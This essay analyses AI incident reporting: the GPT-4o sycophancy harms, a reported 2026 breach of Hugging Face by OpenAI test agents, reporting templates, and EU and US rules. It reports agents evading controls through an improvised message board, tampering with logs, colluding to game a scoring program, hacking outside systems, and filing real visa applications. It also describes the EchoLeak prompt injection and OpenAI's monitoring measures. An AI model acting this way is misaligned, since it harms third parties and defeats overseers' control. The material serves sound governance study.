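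It is also unclear when OpenAI found out. The company had the emails in March, decided on 27 April that HH was misbehaving, faced the Raines' lawsuit in August and published its estimates in October. If a reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, it could have run from any of these dates, and OpenAI could have argued for the latest.

For this kind of harm, a report could cover a model version and a period of use instead of a single event. The developer could measure signs of distress before and after each update and report any increase above a preset limit. For example, if the share of users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania rose from 0.07 to 0.10 per cent, about 240,000 more people would show them in a week, even if no individual conversation seemed serious enough to report. The developer would have to use the same detection method throughout, but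 OpenAI has warned that its future measurements may not be comparable with its past ones.

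## Three accounts of the 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and no customer was using the agents.

The breach is much easier to date than the harm people attribute to GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote an account of it from its own records, outside researchers wrote one after studying what the agents had done, and *New York Times* reporters wrote one after seeing employees' messages. The evidence about pressure to release comes from the reporters.

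### Warnings before the breach

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI lists several occasions when its staff or monitoring tools noticed that something was wrong.

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and saw forbidden internet access. | OpenAI describes no response. |
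| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged activity in the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and the message board. | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
| 4–5 July | An internal software service failed. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. |
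| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach, which OpenAI later dated to 11–13 July. | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved. | OpenAI told Hugging Face and stopped the test. It told the public on 21 July. |

Early coverage suggested a shorter delay. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* noted that at least a week passed between the agents' first misbehaviour and OpenAI's discovery that they were responsible. According to dates OpenAI gave later, its staff first saw the message board about eight weeks before that discovery.

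The 27 June alert, which gave Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) its headline, is the most useful entry because people looked at the evidence and made a choice. OpenAI's record of that choice leaves out who received the on-call staff's advice, what criteria they used, whether they knew what the other team had seen in May, and whether stopping the test would have delayed anything.

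Responders had identified the message board by 27 June, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of it in early July. This may be what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, since information the company held had not reached the people in charge.

OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The appeal to hindsight is fair for May, when one team saw odd behaviour that had not yet done obvious damage, but it is less convincing for July. By 5 July responders knew that they had an administrator-level compromise, and two days later the tests were running again. One can question whether two days was long enough without knowing about the breach of Hugging Face. Before restarting the tests, OpenAI did fix the weaknesses it knew about, and the agents later exploited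 one that nobody had known about.

### Stopping a test by default

OpenAI's action plan covers security, monitoring, incident response and alignment (training models to act as people intend). Much of the plan is technical, such as stricter limits on what test systems can reach, but some parts change who makes decisions and how quickly they make them.

OpenAI is extending software that reads models' written reasoning and checks their actions for signs of cheating or sabotage. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

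On 27 June the test went on because the responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that it was safe to continue. On the night before *Challenger*'s launch, Thiokol's engineers were instead expected to show that it was unsafe to launch.

OpenAI believes its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The June alert had already reached responders two weeks before the breach, so the rule about pausing would probably have made more difference than another warning.

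In the plan, OpenAI also promises to list the behaviours that staff must escalate and to "clarify decision rights", including who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. The second promise suggests that responsibility for these decisions was unclear in June, though OpenAI does not put it that way. Several of the measures were still in development in August, and the plan gives no completion dates.

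### What OpenAI wrote about deadlines, staffing and competition

In its account of the warnings, its lessons and its action plan, OpenAI does not name a deadline, a staffing level or a competitor as a factor in the breach. The closest passage is at the end of the plan, where the company says it is "looking closely at the process and operating practices" behind its detection and response. Those practices could include staffing and schedules, or only the way alerts reach managers.

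OpenAI also explains that its network controls "balanced security and utility" based on its understanding of the threat at the time, because some research tasks needed software packages or web pages. This trade-off between safety and useful research is not necessarily the same as commercial pressure.

According to the report, a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the damage, which counts against the idea that a product launch caused the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, was also involved but did less damage. Research teams can also have deadlines, though, and the same people and systems may support both research and products.

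OpenAI says its report focuses on technical lessons, and it is reviewing its response process separately. Readers therefore can't tell whether anyone asked about pressure and found none, or never asked. The NTSB's report on Uber left the same uncertainty about that company's end-of-year goal.

### Six days at OpenAI

The second account comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's premises. They had planned two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they questioned how it had compiled their data and pointed out gaps.

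The researchers studied about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some logs were unreliable because agents had tampered with parts of them. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to give much of the analysis to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

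Both accounts trace the agents' behaviour to impossible test tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. It also found that its training had rewarded models for similar shortcuts. The two accounts' agreement is weaker evidence than independent findings would be, because OpenAI drew on the outside researchers' work for its report.

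OpenAI writes that the agents looked for solutions to copy, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The difference affects the remedy. Better protection for the answers would deal with copying, but an agent trying to fool the scorer would still have a reason to look for weaknesses elsewhere. Removing impossible tasks would help in either case, so a fuller report would include when OpenAI first learned that some tasks might be impossible.

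OpenAI limited the researchers' investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation process and its planned remedies. The sighting in May was too early for them to examine. The alert of 27 June fell within the period, but their questions were about what the agents did, not why staff let the test continue.

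The start date may have excluded another attack as well as the sighting in May. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that in September a coalition of AI researchers announced evidence that OpenAI's agents had also attacked a popular software service in May.

### Whether the inquiry was independent

Wijk and colleagues call their investigation independent. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models for the work, which they value at about $400,000. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also calls METR and Redwood independent.

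The terms of the inquiry give reasons to doubt that description. OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and could redact any information that was not already public. The researchers quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in a private report to OpenAI, which allowed only 30 in the published version, so they paraphrased others. They write that the published version notes anything else OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions.

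In an unusual footnote, the researchers also admit that two considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction: METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. The researchers stand by their substantive findings and deserve credit for the disclosure, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been different.

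They reply to such doubts that bringing in outside researchers early is "very valuable". OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and its staff answered questions while still dealing with the incident. The report came out 36 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, whereas the NTSB took 20 months to finish its report on the Uber crash. California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report a breach that injured nobody, so the researchers could not rely on the law to give them access.

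The team OpenAI picked was not especially friendly to it, either. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist and one of the three investigators, had posted a list of 13 points he thought OpenAI should explain, including whether the two models had colluded.

The case for early access is persuasive for the agents' behaviour, which nobody outside OpenAI could have studied without the transcripts. But it does not make the inquiry independent on organisational pressure, which the researchers had no mandate to investigate. The NTSB also relied on Uber's cooperation, but Uber had no power to exclude management from the NTSB's report.

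Soon after OpenAI disclosed the breach, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst of them in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several major developers acted against their users' intentions.

In the full investigation METR proposes, investigators would establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and whether the agents tried to deceive anyone. They would then look for the cause in the models' training and assess whether the planned remedies would work. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could publish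 basic facts sooner.

The August investigation was one of these narrower inquiries, since it excluded the earlier training incidents and the remedies. Even the full version would have a gap, because the root causes METR wants to find are mostly in how developers train and run their models, and the questions The Decoder lists do not cover deadlines, workload or who approved a test. Investigators who could interview staff could easily add questions about these.

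### Emails about a release date

The third account is the only one in which managers discuss a schedule. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

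The *Times* viewed messages, written before the breach, that set out the employees' concerns. They are better evidence than recollections alone because hindsight could not have shaped them. The headline's "ignored" is a little misleading, since the executives answered. If the employees' account is accurate, the executives weighed a warning against a release date and chose the date, which is more informative than not replying would have been.

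OpenAI's own report supports part of the employees' complaint. The company writes that it had monitored models' reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding, rather than in research work such as these tests. This gap in monitoring seems close to the one the employees described.

The link to the breach is less certain. The phrase "months before" does not establish which tests or models the emails concerned, and the model mainly responsible for the breach had no release date to meet. But a decision not to improve monitoring could have affected every model OpenAI tested, including prototypes. Its effect on the breach depends on whether the changes the employees asked for would have covered the hacking test.

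Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. This account is more specific than anything in OpenAI's report, but it does not establish that Brockman or Stuckey answered the emails or knew about the alert on 27 June.

Outside security researchers described a similar attitude. They said they had found flaws that could expose OpenAI's internal messages, code and users' conversations, and that the company at first disregarded their reports. Joshua Saxe, of the security firm Abundant Security, thought OpenAI had focused more on beating its competitors than on securing its systems. Saxe was inferring OpenAI's motives from outside the company, while the researchers were describing how it had handled their own reports.

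### OpenAI's explanation and a former employee's

Brockman gave a different explanation in a blog post quoted in The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. He wrote that the incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". People who underestimated the models could have left the test running even if they were careful and had plenty of time.

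His explanation and the employees' are compatible. A company that underestimates a risk will see little harm in hurrying, and hurrying leaves it less time to find out that its estimate is wrong. The NASA managers who accepted O-ring erosion were in a hurry and also underestimated the risk. To separate the two causes here, an investigator would need to know what OpenAI's staff believed about the models after the sighting in May, and whether anyone revised that belief after the alert in June.

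David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, puts more weight on speed. He helped draft the company's main safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* summarises his 3 October essay in *The Atlantic*, in which he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He objected to its practice of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appear.

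Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson cited the Hugging Face breach as one example of where this leads. He also felt that the company's pace made it nearly impossible to change its thinking from within. Robinson criticised the company under his own name, and he was unusually well placed to observe many launches. But he was describing a culture, and the reports of his essay do not connect a particular deadline to a decision about the hacking test.

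An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and pauses training or holds models back when necessary. There is some support for this. After the breach, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and wrote that it wanted to take the time necessary to meet its safety standards. The pause is evidence of what OpenAI was willing to do in August, when the breach was public, but not of how executives treated a request for more monitoring months earlier.

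Competition was intense by September. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI started a mathematics experiment after seeing online rumours that its rival Anthropic had already succeeded at it, while both companies were tentatively planning to go public as soon as the end of the year. This report and the "Code Orange" memo of October 2025 are both good evidence of pressure at OpenAI, but neither is from the right month to explain the decision.

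### The three accounts compared

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues | Frenkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical cause | Impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. Training had rewarded similar shortcuts. | Agents with impossible tasks worked together to fool the scoring program. | Employees had warned that OpenAI was not monitoring tests properly. |
| Missed warnings | A sighting in late May, an alert on 27 June and a service failure on 4–5 July. | May was outside their dates, and OpenAI's investigation process was outside their scope. | Two employees' emails, months before the breach, and outside researchers' reports of security flaws. |
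| Decision-makers | On-call staff and unnamed leaders. | They studied the agents' decisions rather than the staff's. | Top executives, who answered the emails. Brockman and Stuckey made many daily security decisions. |
| Pressure | None recorded. A review of "process and operating practices" continues. | Not part of their investigation. | Executives wanted tests to move quickly so that models came out on time. |

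The two most important pieces of organisational evidence, the employees' emails and the alert of 27 June, come from different accounts. An on-call responder who knew that executives wanted tests finished quickly might have hesitated to stop one. No evidence made public so far establishes that the responders knew this, or that it influenced their advice.

OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing the dates of the emails, the tests they concerned and the messages that responders exchanged on 27 June. Others may see these records even if OpenAI does not publish them. Attorneys general from 15 states have asked the company to preserve its evidence about the breach, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August.

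## What current AI incident forms and laws ask for

Subpoenas may eventually reveal the messages of 27 June, but few AI incidents attract that much attention. For the rest, what gets recorded depends on what the report form asks for and what the law requires. The published forms ask detailed questions about the AI system but very few about the company behind it. Most of the laws apply only after severe harm.

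### Five forms compared

The European Commission has drafted an incident report template for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and published another for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. In 2025 the OECD set out 29 criteria for a common reporting framework, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University proposed components for a mandatory scheme. Sidhu and colleagues compared these frameworks, treating the Commission's two templates as one, before writing their own template.

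*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) instead starts from what an investigator needs and lists the data that could explain an incident involving an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser. A dash in the table means the comparison or proposal describes no such question.

| Form | System | Timeline | Harm | Cause | Organisation | Certainty |
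|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | EU database number, serial or batch number, software version | Start, end and detection dates | Type and severity, mainly for users | What went wrong and the likely cause, with the root cause to follow | — | Only a "likely" cause at first |
| OECD | Context of use, autonomy, other systems involved | Yes | Type, severity and a wide range of affected groups | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as misuse and human error | — | — |
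| CSET | System cards, model cards and datasheets | Yes | Type, severity, frequency and whether anyone can remedy the harm | Detailed categories | The surrounding context | — |
| Ezell and colleagues | Exact version, runtime settings, tools | Timestamps in the logs | — | Logs and other records that point to causes in the system, its context or its reasoning | — | — |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Name, version, intended and actual use, known limitations | Start, detection and end dates | Type, people affected, economic damage | Free text and a list of factors to tick | Boxes for "organisational context" and "governance or policy gaps" | Known, estimated or unknown, for dates and amounts |

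The forms differ partly because their designers disagree about what a report is for. The Commission asks for product numbers, which help an authority identify the right system quickly. CSET asks for model cards, in which developers describe a model's intended use and limits. These are more useful to someone looking for a cause.

Even the dates involve judgement. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission does not define "end date", which could mean the day engineers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Their template uses the day the system returned to normal functioning. For the sycophantic GPT-4o update, that would be 29 April 2025, when OpenAI finished restoring the previous version. But the previous version was also too flattering, so the form would record the problem as over based on the company's idea of "normal".

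### What a company would probably answer

The Commission asks "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" The broadband company in the invented case could truthfully answer that its chatbot gave customers the wrong cancellation period because the model produced a false statement, and its report would stop at "model error". The Commission expects a definitive root cause in the final report, but a company that has already blamed the model has little reason to look further.

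The OECD's distinction between a direct cause and a contributing factor is more helpful, because a shortened test period could count as a contributing factor. But the nearest category that Sidhu and colleagues mention is human error. Uber could have ticked that category for the operator who was watching television, without mentioning that the company had removed the second operator to run more cars.

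The template by Sidhu and colleagues has the best question, which asks for suspected contributing factors, including "non-technical factors related to human use, organisational, or governance context", where applicable. A list to tick follows. The broadband company would probably tick "model issue" and perhaps "governance or policy gaps", since nobody had tested questions about contracts. It is less likely to tick "organisational context", because the person completing the form may work for the executive who moved the launch, and "where applicable" allows them to leave the subject out.

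An honest writer might also leave out schedule pressure if they saw it as a normal part of the work, as people at NASA did. The template lacks more specific questions that might remind them, such as whether anyone had dropped a test or moved a deadline. A ticked box also gives little information, because "organisational context" could mean a rushed launch, a staff shortage or a badly run meeting.

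The template's certainty labels are a good idea, but they apply only to dates and amounts. It lists every contributing factor as "suspected", so a cause supported by a dated email looks the same as a guess. A form could easily mark each organisational cause as "known" or "potential", as one classification scheme hosted by the AI Incident Database already does for technical causes.

### Records to report and records to keep

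Ezell and colleagues modelled their framework on methods from other industries. One of these, aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, has four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, the conditions that lead to unsafe acts, and the acts themselves. Their own framework for agents has three kinds of cause:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions.
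- **Contextual factors** come from the task, the tools and the information available to the agent.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly.

The framework has no equivalent of aviation's two organisational levels. Its contextual factors include a time limit on the agent's task, so an investigator using it would ask how long the agent had to finish its work but not how long the company had to test the agent. Ezell and colleagues use the GPT-4o update as an example of a system factor and trace the flattery to changes in training, but they do not discuss OpenAI's decision to launch despite its testers' doubts. They say their list is not exhaustive, and an organisational category would fit easily above the other three.

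Their advice on evidence is more complete. They want a report to include the exact model version, links to public documentation and a description of the agent's tools. Developers would keep the more sensitive material and give it to investigators on request, including full logs of what the agent received and did, its written reasoning, and a record of changes to each version.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, illustrates the need for more detailed incident records. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. Public notices explained the attack but not why Copilot followed the instructions. To find out, an investigator would need to see the email as Copilot received it, Copilot's reasoning, and the changes Microsoft made afterwards.

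Companies may not have the records by the time somebody asks. Ezell and colleagues found that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered to store nothing for some approved customers. There are good privacy reasons for this, but if a harm takes months to come to light, there may be no log of it.

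These records would explain more about the agent's behaviour than about the company's decisions. The monitoring guidelines by Sidhu and colleagues go a little further, calling for a time-stamped record of model updates, changes to safeguards and deployment approvals. An approval record would have shown who signed off the GPT-4o update.

### What European law requires

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems. These include death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition leaves out near misses. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers must report a disruption of infrastructure within two days, a death within ten days and anything else within 15 days.

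Deadlines this short suit an alert, but the organisational facts would have to come in a later report. The NTSB took 20 months to report on the Uber crash.

Few companies are likely to file under Article 73 soon. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

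Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, describes what they should report. Under its third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, providers should give the chain of events that led to the incident and a root-cause analysis that describes the model's outputs and "the factors that contributed to their generation".

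That wording covers why a model produced an output, but not why a company released the model. OpenAI could have satisfied it for the GPT-4o update by explaining how users' ratings had weakened the main training signal, without mentioning the testers' concerns or how often it wanted users to return. A company could volunteer these facts, and a regulator could ask for them, but the draft does not prompt either to do so. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU had not yet explained how to carry out a root-cause analysis or what information to base it on.

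OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI. But the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation of such an incident, or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

### Why the breach did not qualify in California

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million risks a penalty of up to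 $1 million for each violation.

According to GovAI, officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the first three clearly do not fit what is known about the breach.

| Incident that a developer must report | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without permission, and this results in death or injury. | Nobody has reported a death or injury. |
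| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the scale at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. | The known damage was far below this. |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury. | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody has reported a death or injury. |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour do not count. | Agents used a message board without permission and tampered with some logs during a test of hacking ability. |

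The fourth category is more debatable. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive the company, so the exception for evaluations may not apply. But the state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and the developer judges it first, when deciding whether to report.

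Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 53, considers it a mistake that the law did not cover the breach, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, before signing the narrower SB 53.

Even if the breach had qualified, a report might have contained little about OpenAI's decisions. SB 53 requires the reporting form to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not require the form to cover causes. The question about internal use is valuable because it covers incidents that no customer could notice. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

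Organisational pressure is more likely to come to light through the law's whistleblower rules. Developers must set up an internal channel for raising concerns, and they may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who discloses information about catastrophic risks or violations of the law. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring might qualify for protection if their jobs included assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester at the broadband company would not, because her employer had not trained a model of that size and wrong cancellation periods are not a catastrophic risk.

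OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. By this OpenAI means conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information. The change would address the gap in OpenAI's own monitoring before the breach. But a requirement to monitor would not by itself oblige a company to report what it finds, and the definition would omit attacks on a developer's own systems, such as the one OpenAI discovered on 4–5 July.

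New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version of the bill tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version instead adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. This definition is broader in some respects, since it includes deception that has not yet harmed anyone, but the same difficulty would arise in New York for a breach like the one at Hugging Face. Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

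### Federal rules and requests

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, identify several narrower duties. Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires notice of certain leaks of personal data. If no such rule applies, a developer that discovers alarming behaviour during a test may have no clear duty to disclose it.

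The rule for listed companies may soon matter more, since Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October 2026. The rule covers the nature, scope and timing of an incident and its likely effect on the business. An investor would not necessarily learn whether a rushed release had contributed to the incident.

Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas has introduced a bill that would cover a much wider range of discoveries. According to the Gladewater Mirror, his AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report them to the Department of Commerce. They include a model trying to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of its weights, and evidence that it could attack critical infrastructure or speed up AI development on its own. Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours.

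The bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face agents, because they had tried to avoid controls and the bill does not require an injury. Developers could file a short first report and add to it later, leaving time to investigate organisational causes. But every reportable event in the Mirror's account concerns what a model did or could do. A company that knowingly cut its safety tests would have nothing to report until the model misbehaved.

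The White House acted faster. In October 2026 its new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Within days it asked Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, to design a process for doing so. How the government could enforce this is unclear, since Merken and Scarcella had found no general federal duty a few weeks earlier. The process could still influence what companies record, and Michael could include questions about release decisions.

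On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with the National Security Agency and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency), published ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test agents. The document uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" throughout because an executive order requires agencies to do so, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes.

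It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Neither definition requires harm to anyone outside the developer. Hoefer's example is an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there over May and August. The department processed none of them, and SB 53 would probably not have required a report.

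The definition excludes actions that an attacker prompted, so EchoLeak would not count. This separates hijacked agents from agents that cross a boundary by themselves, but a company may not know which type it has until it investigates.

### A record of the decision to restart

Two of the October practices come closer to addressing organisational pressure than anything in the state laws. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that developers should assess the risks before a training run or test, and start or resume it only when leadership is satisfied with the risk. After an incident, they should document the decision to resume and the remaining risk.

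If OpenAI had followed these practices when it restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, it would have recorded that decision and the risk it thought it was accepting. Staff would have written the record before anyone knew about Hugging Face, so hindsight could not have influenced it. Investigators could compare it with the executives' emails about finishing tests quickly.

In that account, the practices do not ask leaders to record any deadline they were trying to meet. One risk assessment can also cover several runs, so a company could rely on an old assessment when its schedule changed. Leaders who want to release a model on time may be satisfied too easily, so the document's call for independent external auditors is useful.

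Lawyers may keep some of these records confidential. Frances Green, the lawyer who wrote the National Law Review article, advises companies to investigate incidents and write after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. This is ordinary advice, and sensible for a company expecting lawsuits. But a company would be most likely to admit in an after-action report that it had hurried, and privilege could keep that admission from regulators and other developers.

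NIST is still working on incident reporting. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the agency's May workshop drew more than 400 participants, who recommended, among other things, common formats for documenting and reporting incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will examine how its information-sharing guidance could cover technical evidence and "incident context". If NIST interprets context to include deadlines, staffing and approvals, American companies could have a standard place to record them.

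### GovAI's proposals

GovAI's brief argues that existing rules have not brought recent incidents to light. The public learned about them from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies whose systems the agents had entered, and the developers themselves.

Its first two recommendations would extend reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI might then have had to report the message board that an internal team saw around 26 May, or the alert of 27 June, depending on the definition of a near miss. An improvised message board among supposedly isolated agents looks like a near miss now, but the staff who advised continuing the test evidently did not think it was serious enough to stop.

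GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Unlike METR and Redwood, whose scope OpenAI limited, an investigator with a legal mandate could ask why staff let the test continue and whether they felt pressure to finish it.

A fourth proposal is for more reliable ways to tell whose agents took an action. When Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI first contacted it as a customer. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, so no deadline would have helped until it found out.

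GovAI wants the rules to specify which data developers must preserve, and that choice will strongly affect whether investigators can find organisational causes. The October practices list model weights, intermediate versions, network logs and rejected actions. An investigator could use these to work out how an agent escaped, but would also need the company's emails, release schedules and approval records to learn that an executive had asked for tests to move faster. A preservation rule that covered only technical data might mislead investigators, because they would find plenty of evidence for technical causes and none for anything else.

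Finally, GovAI would require developers to plan how to fix the failures and share the lessons, and would have someone follow up. OpenAI's plan after the breach had no completion dates, so outsiders can't easily check its progress.

### Too many reports

The main objection to wider reporting duties is that they could overwhelm companies and regulators. Sidhu and colleagues accept that such duties may increase the burden on both, particularly if somebody has to read each report. Staff who spend more time filling in forms have less time to fix problems, and an important warning can get lost among trivial ones. Ezell and colleagues point out that regulators may also lack people with the technical knowledge to analyse the reports.

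How serious this is depends on the type of incident. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company, reports that between July and October 2026, four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents. The writer's own tally is over 80. A regulator could read 80 reports in four months without much difficulty. A duty to report near misses would produce more, perhaps many more, but NASA already handles about 10,000 aviation reports a month.

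OpenAI's estimates imply that about 560,000 of its chatbot users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A separate report for each would mean more reports from one company in a week than NASA receives in four and a half years. But Sidhu and colleagues also describe the opposite argument, that harms which look insignificant one by one can be severe in aggregate, and these cases are a good example. It would be more sensible for a developer to report the rate of such cases for each model version, and to report deaths and serious injuries individually.

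The burden also depends on how much each report must contain. Sidhu and colleagues recommend a short first report with the facts the writer can reasonably provide, followed by more detail if necessary. Questions about deadlines and approvals belong mostly in the follow-up to serious incidents, since answering them properly means searching emails and interviewing managers. For a near miss, it might be enough to ask for the date of the next planned release and the name of whoever decided to continue. California still has to decide how to sort the information it receives, and *Trust but Verify* predicts that this choice will affect how the state manages risks for years.

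Wider reporting duties would help less with incidents that developers are slow to notice. On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing, and according to the TechRadar article, the company did not detect it for 72 days. Under a 15-day limit that starts on discovery, Anthropic could have reported the tip 87 days after the model sent it and still met the deadline.

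## Tesla Autopilot crashes that the company did not learn about

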